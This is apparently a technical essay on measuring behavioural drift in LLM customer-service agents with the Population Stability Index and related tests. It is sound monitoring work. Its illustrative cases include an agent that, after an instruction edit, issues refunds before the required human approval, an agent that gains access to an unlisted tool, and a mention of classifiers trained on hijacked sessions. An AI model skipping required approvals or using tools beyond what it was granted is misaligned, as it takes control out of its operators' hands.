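PSI got its name from a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, which is also the earliest reference to it that Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, could find. Lewis applied it to credit scores and gave three readings:

- Below 0.10, the current population resembles the original one and the lender need not act.
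- Between 0.10 and 0.25, the lender should investigate.
- Above 0.25, the population has changed substantially and the lender may have to rebuild the scoring formula.

Lewis did not derive these values from a statistical test, and the next section covers whether they are justified. Other authors use different values. Sudjianto and Burakov, for example, give 0.02 and 0.10 as the boundaries for moderate and significant change.

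By Lewis's readings, the business desk's PSI of 0.027 means no change. Yet the agent now issues 300 refunds a week, compared with 200 at its old rate for the same number of calls. If the refund share kept growing and only the search share fell to offset it, the refund share would have to rise from 8% to about 17.5% before PSI reached 0.10.

The same thing happens in the earlier consumer desk example, where a new version of the language model refunded 300 customers a week whose cases the old version would have escalated. If the agent's other calls stayed the same, PSI would be only about 0.054, even though the agent had stopped escalating three-quarters of the cases it used to hand over.

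The calculation is correct in both examples. PSI adds up changes across everything the agent does, and most of that hasn't changed. The formula also doesn't account for which tools matter. A shop cares much more about a change in refunds than a change in searches, but PSI treats both as shares of calls.

### Showing the contribution of each bin

An operator should therefore report each bin's contribution alongside the total. This takes no extra calculation, because the PSI is the sum of those contributions. Credit-scoring software already reports them. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes output with a column that lists each bin's contribution to the PSI.

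At the business desk, refunds account for 60% of the PSI of 0.027, searches for 25% and escalations for 15%. At the consumer desk, more than three-quarters of the PSI of 0.054 comes from the fall in escalations. A team with these figures would know which actions to investigate, even though neither total reaches Lewis's first boundary.

Very different changes can produce the same total PSI. Ba makes this point about a related test, where a small shift across all categories can give the same result as a large shift in two. Suppose that in another week, searches by the business desk's agent fall from 40% to 32.5% of its calls, read_order rises from 30% to 35.5%, send_reply rises from 20% to 22%, and refunds and escalations stay the same. PSI is again about 0.027. The shop might reasonably ignore this week, but it would want to investigate the one with the extra refunds.

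For the related test, Ba suggests shortlisting the categories that account for more than twice an equal share of the total, which is more than 40% with five tools. If the shop applied this rule to PSI, refunds would be on the list, but escalations would not, although they also rose by half. With so few tools, the shop can easily read the whole column.

A tool's contribution to the PSI shows that its share of calls has changed, which doesn't always mean that the agent uses the tool differently. Suppose the agent starts making one extra refund call in each of the week's 125 sessions and otherwise behaves as before. The refund share rises to about 12.4%, so the shares of the other four tools fall. Those four tools together contribute about a tenth of the resulting PSI, even though the agent called each of them as often as before. Reporting each tool's average number of calls per session next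 to its share would show which tools the agent uses more or less often.

The direction of each change should also be shown, because PSI doesn't capture it. The columns in the first table of this section are enough for that, and a dashboard could show the same ones.

### Dividing continuous features into bins

When the feature is which tool the agent calls, each tool is its own bin. For a continuous feature such as session length, the shop can use quantile bins, as it did for refund sizes. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses PSI this way for multi-agent systems, dividing the baseline data into quantile bins and then counting the new data in the same bins.

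The number of bins affects the result. Suppose the shop sorts the 500 baseline sessions by length and divides them into ten bins of 50. The next four weeks also have 500 sessions, but the ninth bin now holds 20 and the tenth holds 80, while the other bins haven't changed. Some fairly long sessions have become very long, and PSI is about 0.083. If the shop had used five bins of 100 instead, the ninth and tenth bins would be a single bin with 100 sessions in both periods, and PSI would be zero.

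Merging bins can never raise PSI, and with a single bin it is always zero, so using too few bins can hide drift. But with 50 bins, each would hold only ten baseline sessions, and chance alone would typically change that count by about three. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that PSI may mostly reflect such noise when bins hold very few observations. Many people use 10 or 20 bins without much justification, according to *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*. Ten seems reasonable for the shop's four-week windows. A single week has only about 125 sessions, or 12 or 13 in each of ten bins, so five bins would be safer there.

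Equal-width bins are easier to read because each one covers the same range, say 100 seconds. But as with refund sizes, most sessions would fall into the lowest bins, and some of the bins for long sessions might be empty.

*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* shows in a simulation how often empty bins can prevent PSI from being calculated. The simulation compared 1,000 values from a bell-shaped distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from the same distribution or from one shifted by up to 2.5 standard deviations. An automatic rule chose equal-width bins for each comparison. PSI could be calculated in only 4 of the 1,800 comparisons, because in the rest at least one bin was empty in one of the two samples. With four wide bins, PSI was usually defined, but small samples with large shifts still often left a bin empty. The automatic rule made this a severe test because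 it produced many narrow bins, but a monitoring program that chooses its own bins could have the same problem.

The shop must keep the bin edges fixed between comparisons, whichever bins it chooses. If a program recalculated the ten quantile bins from each week's data, every bin would again hold about 10% of the sessions, so PSI would be close to zero even if every session had doubled in length. Some programs calculate the edges from the baseline and current data combined, as the rule in the simulation did. That can still reveal a change, but the edges move every week, so the shop could not compare one week's PSI with the next. It is best to store the edges with the baseline and change them only when the baseline changes.

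The choice of baseline matters more for quantile bins than for tools. PSI is symmetric for a given set of bins, but quantile edges are computed from the baseline period. Ba notes that swapping the two periods can therefore change the PSI value. This doesn't happen when each tool is a bin, because the bins are the same in both periods.

Even well-chosen bins lose information. A session of 3,000 seconds counts the same as one of 400 if both fall into the top bin. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) advises lenders to test the ungrouped values as well, because these can shift before the share of values in each bin does. PSI also ignores the order of the bins, as Tom (2022) notes in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. In the example with ten bins, PSI would still be 0.083 if the 30 extra sessions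 in the tenth bin had come from the first bin instead of the ninth.

### Empty bins and new tools

Suppose someone gives the business desk's agent a sixth tool, apply_discount, and 25 of the week's 2,500 calls go to it. The tool's current share is 1% and its baseline share is zero, so calculating *p*/*q* means dividing by zero. With the current share fixed at 1%, the tool's contribution to PSI grows without limit as the baseline share approaches zero, so in practice PSI is infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that this happens when a category is missing from either population. PSI would therefore also be infinite in a week when the agent never called escalate.

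Empty bins are even more common in other features. In the shop's table of transitions between tools, 12 of the 30 cells are zero.

The formula that Potgieter and colleagues give for PSI avoids this problem by skipping any bin that is empty in the current window. The result is finite, but it can fall when an agent stops using a tool entirely, even though the drift has got worse. If the business desk's escalations fell from the usual 50 a week to one, that bin would contribute about 0.077 to the total, but if they fell to zero, it would contribute nothing.

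#### Adding a small constant

The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small constant, but the choice of constant then largely determines the result. The new tool contributes about 0.092 if its baseline share is set to 0.000001, and about 0.046 if it is set to 0.0001. Making the constant ten times smaller adds about 0.023 each time, and there is no obvious value to choose.

The choice of constant can move PSI across one of Lewis's boundaries. If the new tool's 1% comes out of the share for searches in the week with a PSI of 0.027, PSI rises to about 0.12 with the smaller constant and 0.076 with the larger one. By Lewis's readings, the shop should investigate in the first case and do nothing in the second, although the agent behaved identically in both. Programs often set the constant by default, and few users will look for it.

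#### Smoothing the counts

Smoothing adds a small amount to the count in every bin before the program calculates the shares. If the shop adds one call to each of its six bins, the baseline has one apply_discount call out of 10,006. The new tool then contributes about 0.048 to the index.

Smoothing has an advantage over a fixed constant because it accounts for how much data the baseline contains. A tool's absence from 1,000 calls is weaker evidence than its absence from 10,000, and the same smoothing reduces the new tool's contribution to about 0.022 with the smaller baseline.

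But the shop still has to choose how much to add. *Criteria-Aware EMT-Based Short-Term Voltage Performance Index for Dynamic Assessment* (2026), a paper on power grids, uses smoothing to avoid empty bins in Kullback-Leibler divergences. It notes that adding the same amount to every bin makes the distribution more even, so smaller amounts distort the shares less. In its tests, any amount from 0.001 to 1 gave the same ranking of events. That is reassuring if the goal is only to rank weeks by how much they differ from the baseline. It doesn't help much with a fixed alert threshold, because the new tool's contribution at the business desk would fall from about 0.115 to 0.048 as the amount rose from 0.001 to 1.

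The distortion also grows with the number of bins. An agent with 20 tools has a 400-cell table of transitions, so adding one to each cell would add 400 invented transitions to a week with only about 2,500 real ones.

*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes a form of smoothing with no setting to choose, called the Unstable Population Indicator. It divides one extra observation equally among all the bins and adds the resulting fraction to both shares inside the logarithm, leaving the difference (*p* − *q*) in front of the logarithm unchanged. This keeps the measure symmetric and finite, and the result is almost the same as PSI when every bin is well filled. With the shop's six bins and 12,500 calls across both windows, the new tool would contribute about 0.066.

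The indicator removes an arbitrary setting, but its value depends on the size of the windows. With ten times as many calls in both windows, the same 1% share for the new tool would contribute about 0.089. The paper found that the indicator was more sensitive to population size when a category started out empty. An operator could reasonably use it if the windows stay about the same size. Another option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite when a bin is empty. Ba recommends it for small categories.

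#### Using an "other" bin

The shop could also put rare and unknown tools into a single bin called "other". This works if the bin already contains some baseline calls. For example, if eight of an agent's 20 tools together account for 2% of its baseline calls, calls to a new tool could go in the same bin without making PSI infinite.

Merging rare tools into an "other" bin avoids choosing a constant but hides what has changed. A new tool would look like a general rise in rare calls. If the agent used the new tool instead of one of the old rare ones, the share of the "other" bin wouldn't change. At the business desk, the only rare tool is escalate, which the shop would want to track separately.

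#### Alerting on new tools separately

A simpler approach is to keep a list of the tools in the baseline and raise a separate alert when the agent calls one that isn't on it. This needs no constant and works from the first call. The alert can also include the tool's name, which is the most useful information for the team. A PSI of 0.12 doesn't identify the tool unless somebody reads the individual contributions.

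Separate alerts also help when a tool's name changes. Suppose a software update renames send_reply to reply_customer. The old name's share falls from 20% to zero and the new name's share rises from zero to 20%. With a constant of 0.000001, PSI would be about 4.9, nearly 20 times Lewis's upper boundary, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. An alert that showed the new name next to the missing old one would make the cause fairly obvious.

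The shop's best choice is to combine a new-tool alert with smoothing. The shop can calculate PSI over the five known tools, leaving out calls to the new one and adding one call to each bin in case the agent stops using a tool. The alert needn't be urgent every time, because the cause will often be a planned release. Someone can check the tool's name against the shop's record of changes in a minute or two. If nobody added apply_discount, the team should find out how the agent got access to it, even if it accounts for only 1% of calls.

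## How large must a PSI value be before it means something?

A PSI calculated from two samples is almost never zero. If the shop split one week's calls at random into two halves, the shares in each half would differ slightly and PSI would be positive, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. The business desk's PSI of 0.027 is therefore evidence of drift only if chance rarely produces a value that large. The probability of that happening by chance depends on the number of observations and the number of bins, and Lewis's boundaries of 0.10 and 0.25 are not adjusted for either.

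Yurdakul's thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), pointed out that lenders were using these boundaries without reference to error rates (how often a boundary raises a false alarm or misses a real shift). Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised the thesis, later published the distribution of PSI when nothing has changed.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose the baseline has *n* observations, the current window has *m*, and both use the same *B* bins. Without drift,

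PSI ≈ (1/*n* + 1/*m*) × χ²(*B* − 1)

Here χ²(*B* − 1) is a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of *B* − 1 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its average is *B* − 1, so chance alone produces an average PSI of (1/*n* + 1/*m*) × (*B* − 1).

When the two shares are close, ln(*p*/*q*) is roughly (*p* − *q*)/*q*, so PSI is roughly Σ (*p* − *q*)²/*q*, the quantity behind Pearson's chi-square test. If both windows come from the same distribution and a bin's true share is *s*, the difference *p* − *q* averages zero and has variance *s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). Dividing the variance by *s* gives the bin's average contribution to PSI, (1 − *s*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). The true shares sum to 1, so the contributions of all *B* bins add up to (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). With enough observations, each difference roughly follows a bell curve, and the sum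 of squares is roughly a scaled chi-square variable. It has *B* − 1 degrees of freedom because the differences sum to zero, so any *B* − 1 of them determine the last.

The table shows the formula's results for ten bins and two windows of equal size. The 5% critical value is the PSI that 5% of comparisons exceed by chance when there is no drift.

| Observations in each window | Average PSI without drift | 5% critical value | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
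|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 2% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost none | almost none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | almost none | almost none |

No single pair of PSI boundaries could suit every sample size. A lender who compared two samples of 100 borrowers from the same population would be told to consider rebuilding the scoring formula nearly one time in five. Samples this small do occur in practice. Potgieter and colleagues cite reports from three South African banks as evidence of portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. With a million observations in each window, Lewis's lower boundary is about 3,000 times the critical value, so many borrowers can move between bins before the PSI is high enough to prompt a check. For ten bins and equal windows, 0.10 is the 5% critical value at about 340 observations per window,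 and 0.25 is the 5% critical value at about 135.

The shop has the same difficulty with session lengths. Its baseline has 500 sessions and a typical week has 125. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.09. PSI exceeds 0.10 by chance in 35% of weeks, so the team would investigate roughly every third week for no reason. With five bins, this happens in 4% of weeks. In the earlier example with 500 sessions in both periods, some long sessions became very long and PSI was 0.083. Under Lewis's readings, that requires no action, but it is above the critical value of 0.068, and chance would produce a PSI at least that high only about 1.4% of the time.

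#### How good the approximation is

Simulations support the formula as long as the bins are well filled. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, drew 10,000 pairs of samples without drift and found an average PSI of 0.0183, against the formula's 0.0180. (They report a sample size of 500, but the formula gives 0.0180 for 1,000, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.) In Ba's simulations with five bins, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 5.8% with 100 observations in each window and 5.1% with 500.

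Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected observations in every bin of both windows, or ten to be careful, and at least 400 observations in the smaller window. With 200 observations per window, they found false-positive rates of up to 6.1% for PSI. Lewis's boundaries can produce much larger errors. The shop's 125 sessions a week fall well short of 400. For small samples, Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest permutation or bootstrap methods, which estimate the effect of chance by reshuffling or redrawing the data.

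Treating the baseline as exact causes a much larger error. Some formulas do this by leaving out the 1/*n* term, which is reasonable only if the baseline is far larger than the current window. Ba calculated that with five bins and windows of equal size, leaving it out raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 32%, and the simulations gave similar results.

### Applying the formula to the business desk

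For the business desk's tool shares, *n* is 10,000 calls, *m* is 2,500 and there are five bins. A chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom exceeds 9.49 in 5% of cases, so the critical value is (1/10,000 + 1/2,500) × 9.49, or about 0.0047. The week's PSI of 0.027 is nearly six times that. If every call were an independent observation, a PSI at least this large would occur by chance less than once in ten billion weeks.

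The shop shouldn't trust that number, because calls in the same session are not independent. A customer who writes about 12 lost orders causes a long run of read_order calls, and one who wants several refunds causes several refund calls. The desk's 2,500 calls that week came from only 125 sessions, so a few unusual customers can shift the week's shares considerably.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size *k*, it is

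design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. If calls in one session are no more alike than calls from different sessions, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If every call in a session went to the same tool, ρ would be 1 and a session of 20 calls would be worth a single observation.

If ρ is 0.3 at the business desk, with 20 calls per session, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 10,000 baseline calls then carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones, and the week's 2,500 as much as 370. The critical value rises by the same factor, from 0.0047 to about 0.032. The observed PSI is still 0.027, because the shares haven't changed, but it is now below the critical value. Chance would produce a value at least that large in about 9% of weeks.

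The conclusion depends on ρ, whose value we made up. If ρ were below about 0.25, the PSI of 0.027 would still be significant at the 5% level. The shop can estimate the design effect from its logs. If calls were independent, the number of refunds in a session of 20 calls would have a variance of 20 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 1.5. If the actual variance between sessions is about 10, the design effect for refunds is 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7.

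The problem is much smaller for the consumer desk, because its sessions average only four calls. With the same ρ, its design effect is 1.9. Its baseline has 40,000 calls and each week has 10,000, so the critical value is about 0.0022. The new language model's PSI of 0.054, which someone using Lewis's readings would dismiss, is 24 times the critical value.

#### Why the correction is approximate

The formula assumes sessions of equal length. Long sessions contribute more calls, and if lengths vary a lot, the true design effect is larger.

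The correlation between calls in the same session also differs by tool. Refunds may cluster strongly in a few sessions while replies are spread evenly. At the consumer desk, the agent sends one reply per session on average. If it always sent exactly one, the reply share would vary less than with independent calls, and the design effect for that tool would be below 1. A single correction factor for all five tools averages quite different design effects, so the corrected PSI no longer follows a chi-square distribution exactly.

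#### Resampling whole sessions

In practice, the shop can measure the effect of chance directly. It draws 500 sessions at random from its 500 baseline sessions, putting each one back before drawing the next, and treats them as a mock baseline. It draws another 125 in the same way as a mock week, calculates PSI between the two samples, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. Both samples come from the same sessions, so any difference between them is due to chance. The critical value is the PSI value that 5% of the results exceed.

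This requires no estimate of ρ. Because each session stays whole, the mock samples reproduce the clustering of calls, the uneven session lengths and the differences between tools. The shop should use the same smoothing as in live monitoring, since a mock week will sometimes contain few or no escalations. The calculation takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

A simulated critical value depends on the unit resampled. Du Pisanie and colleagues also simulate critical values, but they draw individual observations from the baseline shares. That suits credit applicants, who mostly apply independently. For the business desk's calls, their method would give a critical value of about 0.0038. This is even lower than the mistaken 0.0047, because the method also treats the baseline shares as exact.

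Resampling sessions doesn't account for dependence between them. If the order database fails for an afternoon, every session that afternoon changes, and a large customer may write in several times about the same problem. Ba notes that real monitoring windows often share conditions in this way, so independence is only approximate. An operator with a year of history can check whether this matters by calculating PSI for past weeks when it knows that nothing changed. If PSI exceeds the critical value in far more than 5% of those weeks, the critical value is too low.

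### Significant changes and important ones

A PSI above the critical value is statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With enough data, even trivial changes are significant. Suppose the refund share rises from 8.0% to 8.2% and the search share falls by the same amount, a change few shops would want an alert about. If both windows had a million independent calls, the PSI would be about 0.00006, three times the critical value for five bins.

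*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients in 2000 and in each year from 2015 to 2020 by age, sex and cancer site. Chi-square tests found significant differences in most comparisons, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. But Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09.

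Lu and colleagues concluded that PSI is more useful than a chi-square test for large samples, because it was small for neighbouring years but reached 2.96 between the age distributions of 2000 and 2016. However, they entered the shares as percentages (13.55 instead of 0.1355), which made PSI 100 times too large. The correct value is about 0.03, which means no difference by the boundaries they used. If they calculated the other comparisons in the same way, none of them reaches 0.10, and the study's main argument for PSI fails.

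With about 243,000 patients in 2000, 288,000 in 2016 and 15 age groups, the 5% critical value is roughly 0.0002. The corrected figures therefore still indicate that the age distribution almost certainly changed, which Lewis's boundaries would have missed. Neither the critical value nor Lewis's boundaries can establish whether the change was important. The share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5%, which might matter a great deal to someone planning hospital services but not to someone else.

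Du Pisanie and colleagues see some merit in both rules of thumb and significance tests, though both have been widely criticised. They consider rules of thumb hard to justify statistically and significance tests questionable when samples are large. They propose two additions.

One is an effect size, which measures how large a difference is and doesn't grow with the amount of data. A common effect size for shares is Cohen's *w*, the square root of Σ (*p* − *q*)²/*q*. It is about 0.18 for the business desk. By Cohen's convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Since PSI is roughly the square of *w*, Lewis's 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to a *w* of about 0.32 and 0.50. Lewis's boundaries are therefore more defensible as rough labels for medium and large differences than as tests. But these labels are also conventions, and they don't reflect what a refund costs.

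The other addition is the overlapping statistic, which measures how much two distributions have in common. For shares, the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. At the business desk, it is 35% + 30% + 20% + 8% + 2%, or 95%, so 5% of the calls would have to go to different tools to restore the baseline shares. A manager can understand this without knowing any statistics, which du Pisanie and colleagues regard as its main attraction. The overlap treats all tools alike, though, and was still 97% after the consumer desk's fall in escalations.

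#### Building a tolerance into the test

Potgieter and colleagues build the tolerated change into the test itself. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is Σ (*p* − *q*)²/*q*, which treats the baseline shares as exact. The user chooses a tolerated deviation δ, and the current population "resembles" the baseline if no bin's true share differs from its baseline share by more than δ. The test checks for evidence that at least one does.

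The critical value comes from a non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the statistic when the true shares have moved by a given amount. Many combinations of changes are within the tolerance, so the test uses the one that would make the statistic largest. An alert then means that a statistic this large would be unlikely under any tolerated combination. The critical value depends on the sample size and the number of bins, so a very large sample doesn't turn every small change into an alert.

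Potgieter and colleagues report that the PRS performed well on real data and in simulations with both small and large samples. They argue that using Lewis's constants leads to rebuilding too often with small samples and not often enough with large ones. They were assessing their own method, but their criticism of Lewis's constants follows from the mathematics above.

The choice of δ needs care when some tools are rare. At the business desk, the PRS is 0.031. Even if we treat calls as independent, the critical value is about 0.015 with a tolerance of one percentage point and about 0.042 with a tolerance of two. The larger tolerance gives no alert, although refunds rose by four points and searches fell by five, because it allows the escalate tool's share to double from 2% to 4%, which alone would add 0.02 to the statistic. The shop could set a separate tolerance for each tool and use the largest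 combination within those limits, though Potgieter and colleagues define a single δ for all bins.

### How precise a PSI value is

An operator who is fairly sure that drift is real will want to know how large it is. Sudjianto and Burakov offer a standard error for PSI, which measures how far the calculated value is likely to be from the true one. For each bin, they square the difference in shares and multiply the result by the sum of 1/(current count) and 1/(baseline count). They then add up the results for all bins and take the square root. For the business desk, the standard error is 0.0036.

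That is probably too small, because the calculation accounts for chance variation in the logarithm, ln(*p*/*q*), but treats the difference (*p* − *q*) as fixed, even though both come from the same counts. Ba's more complete formula lets both terms vary and gives 0.0074, about twice as much. With independent calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true PSI would run from about 0.013 to 0.041. The design effect would widen this interval by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 6.7, making the lower limit negative. PSI cannot be negative, so the method no longer works with so little information.

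Sudjianto and Burakov also suggest testing for drift by dividing PSI by its standard error and comparing the result with a standard normal distribution. This conflicts with Yurdakul and Naranjo's result. Without drift, the square of that ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, so the ratio exceeds 1.96, the usual cut-off for a 5% test, in about 43% of comparisons with five bins and about 92% with ten. Ba explains that the normal distribution fails here because the variance the method relies on shrinks to zero when there is no drift. The chi-square test should therefore be used to detect drift, and the standard error only to describe its size.

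### How much data a real change requires

A PSI below the critical value can mean that nothing has changed or that the windows were too small to tell. Ba's power formula helps to distinguish the two. Power is the probability of detecting a drift of a given size. If *D* is the true divergence and SE its standard error, then

power ≈ Φ(*D*/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*. A second term in the full formula is negligible unless the drift is small relative to its standard error.

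Ba applies this to a simulated banking chatbot with 5,000 messages in each of two weeks. Balance inquiries rise from 25% to 33% of messages, and most of the other topics fall. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is about half of PSI when the drift is small, is 0.0180 with a standard error of 0.0037. The divergence is 4.82 times its standard error, so power is Φ(2.86), or 99.8%. PSI is 0.036, which is above the critical value of about 0.004 but negligible under Lewis's readings.

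Ba's other worked example doesn't support the same criticism. In it, a language model sorts customers' prompts into five categories, and the share of balance inquiries rises from 25% to 40%. Ba gives the PSI as 0.061 and says Lewis's boundaries would miss the drift. But the listed shares give a PSI of 0.20, a level at which Lewis recommends investigating.

Turning the power formula around gives the smallest adequate current window:

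*m* ≥ *c*²*nV*₂ / (*nD*² − *c*²*V*₁)

*V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how much a single observation adds to the variance of the estimate, in the baseline and the current window respectively. The constant *c* is 3.24 for 90% power at the 5% level. To detect a divergence of 0.015 with a baseline of 5,000 messages, the chatbot's operator needs about 2,400 messages in the current window under this rule. If the denominator is zero or negative, the baseline is too small, however much current data the operator collects.

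This rule requires more data than simply detecting drift does, because it sizes the window so that the confidence interval will probably exclude zero, which is harder than exceeding the chi-square critical value. By our calculation, the chi-square test would have 90% power to detect the same chatbot drift with just under 600 messages. Ba's simulated detection rates can't confirm how much data is needed, because they don't match the paper's own formulas.

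For the business desk, with a design effect of 6.7, a chi-square test on one week's calls would detect a true PSI of 0.027 only about 60% of the time. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the agent hasn't changed. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 6,200 calls, or two and a half weeks. With a baseline of 10,000 calls, the test couldn't reliably detect a true PSI below about 0.010, however long the current window.

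### Choosing a threshold for one feature

An operator can combine these calculations into a procedure. We illustrate it with the business desk's tool shares, again using our invented ρ of 0.3.

1. **Fix the bins and windows first.** The critical value depends on both. The shop uses five tools, a four-week baseline and one-week windows.

2. **Decide what change would matter, then convert it to PSI.** The shop's manager might decide that refunds rising from 8% to 12% of calls, at the expense of searches, is the smallest change worth investigating. That is a PSI of about 0.020. Somebody who knows what refunds cost should make this decision, because no statistical formula can.

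3. **Find the critical value by resampling whole sessions.** If the result agrees with the design-effect estimate, it will be about 0.032 at the 5% level. A 5% test every week produces two or three false alarms a year for this feature alone, and monitoring many features at once requires a stricter level for each, as a later section explains.

4. **Compare the two values.** Here the critical value is above the change that matters, so one week of data is too little. With four-week windows, the critical value falls to about 0.013, and the test would detect the rise in refunds about nine times in ten. But it would take longer to do so, because for the first few weeks after a change the window still contains old behaviour. If the shop can't wait, it could track refunds against all other calls as two bins. A weekly test would then detect the rise about 64% of the time, compared with 47% for all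 five tools.

5. **If there is plenty of data, set the threshold by what matters.** At the consumer desk, a rise in refunds from 6% to 8% gives a PSI of about 0.007, well above the critical value of 0.0022. An alert at 0.0022 would often be about changes nobody cares about. A threshold of exactly 0.007 would miss many changes of that size, since the calculated PSI is sometimes below the true one. Something like 0.005 would catch most of them, and chance alone would almost never exceed it.

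6. **Store the threshold with its bins and window sizes, and recalculate it when they change.** If the business desk's traffic halved, the weekly critical value would rise from 0.032 to about 0.057. A team that kept the old threshold would get more false alarms from an agent that was doing the same work for fewer customers.

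## What does PSI miss, and which other measures detect it?

The PSI of an agent's tool shares can stay at zero while its behaviour changes seriously, and a lower threshold or more data won't help. PSI only compares how many observations fall into each bin. It doesn't measure the order of the agent's calls or links between features, and it treats neighbouring and distant bins alike. It also compares just two windows at a time, so it can miss a small change that persists for weeks.

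### Steps in the wrong order

Suppose the shop introduces a rule that an employee must approve every refund above €500. The agent asks for approval by calling escalate, so a session with a large refund normally has four calls: read_order, escalate, issue_refund and send_reply. After someone edits the agent's instructions, it sometimes issues the refund before asking for approval. It still makes the same four calls, so each tool's share stays at 25% and PSI is exactly zero.

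The transitions between tools do change. Say the agent paid first in 4 of the 200 such sessions in the shop's baseline (2%) and in 10 of the latest 50 (20%). A session in the correct order contains three transitions: read_order to escalate, escalate to issue_refund, and issue_refund to send_reply. A session where the agent pays first contains three different ones. If the shop treats each of the six transitions as a bin, each correct transition's share falls from 32.7% to 26.7%, each of the others rises from 0.7% to 6.7%, and PSI is 0.45.

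A chi-square test can also check whether the agent now does something different after a particular tool:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts are those the two windows would have if their proportions were the same. After read_order, the agent paid immediately in 14 of all 250 sessions, or 5.6%, so we would expect 2.8 cases in the latest 50, but there were ten. Adding up the results for both actions in both windows gives 24.5. An expected count of 2.8 is too small for an exact probability, but 24.5 is far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The shop shouldn't add the chi-square values for the other two transitions, because the same decision determines all three and the total would count the same evidence three times. Resampling whole sessions, as in the previous section, avoids this problem.

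A written rule that blocks unapproved refunds would handle this fault better than any statistic. Transitions are more useful for changes in the order of actions that nobody thought to forbid, such as searching the help articles only after replying to the customer.

The main drawback of counting sequences is that it requires a lot of data, especially for longer sequences. With five tools, there are 125 possible sequences of three calls. A recurrent neural network avoids this counting by processing calls one at a time and updating a numerical summary of the session so far. The network that Abbasi and colleagues tested keeps 64 numbers in that summary and has only about 22,000 parameters, so it needs little compute to run. But they trained it on labelled examples of hijacked sessions, which most operators don't have.

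### Features that change together

The shop's consumer desk escalates 400 of its 2,500 sessions in an average week. Suppose 400 sessions a week involve a claim above €200. In the baseline, the agent escalates 360 of the large claims and only 40 of the 2,100 other sessions. Then a software update stops it reading claim amounts correctly, and it escalates 64 large claims and 336 other sessions. There are still 400 escalations and 400 large claims, so PSI is zero for both features. Yet the agent now handles 336 large claims a week by itself, compared with 40 before.

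With only two features, the shop can give each combination its own bin. The four combinations of claim size (large or small) and escalation (yes or no) give a PSI of 0.73. This becomes impractical with more features, because ten features with five bins each have almost ten million combinations.

Comparing correlations is an alternative that takes little computation. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* calculates the correlation between every pair of numerical features in each dataset and reduces the differences to a single number. At the consumer desk, the correlation between large claims and escalations would fall from 0.88 to zero. However, correlations only describe straight-line relationships between pairs, so they can miss more complicated changes.

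#### Training a classifier to tell the windows apart

A more general method is to train a classifier to predict which window a session came from. The shop labels each session as baseline or current, trains the classifier on half of the sessions and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier's AUROC should be about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In the example, the best possible AUROC is about 0.66. With 1,250 test sessions from each window, the AUROC would exceed about 0.52 by chance less than 5% of the time.

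Basic logistic regression would stay at 0.5 here because it adds up a separate effect for each feature, and neither feature's own distribution has changed. A decision tree can find the difference by splitting the sessions by claim size and then by escalation. The shop has to remove timestamps, session numbers and software versions from the data. Otherwise the classifier could separate the windows perfectly even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

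#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training and works on embeddings as well as ordinary numerical features. It measures whether sessions from different windows are less similar than sessions from the same window:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are baseline sessions, *y* and *y*′ are current sessions, and *k* is a similarity score. A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical sessions and close to 0 for very different ones. Without drift, MMD² is close to zero. The shop can estimate how large MMD² could get by chance by shuffling the sessions between the windows many times and recalculating it after each shuffle.

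The user must choose σ, which determines how close two sessions must be to count as similar. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that setting σ too small greatly reduced the chance of detecting drift.

MMD also requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of sessions. Two windows of 2,500 sessions contain about 12.5 million pairs. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* tested a less compute-intensive approximation on 500 synthetic embeddings of 768 numbers each, and the approximation led to the same decision as exact MMD in all three scenarios.

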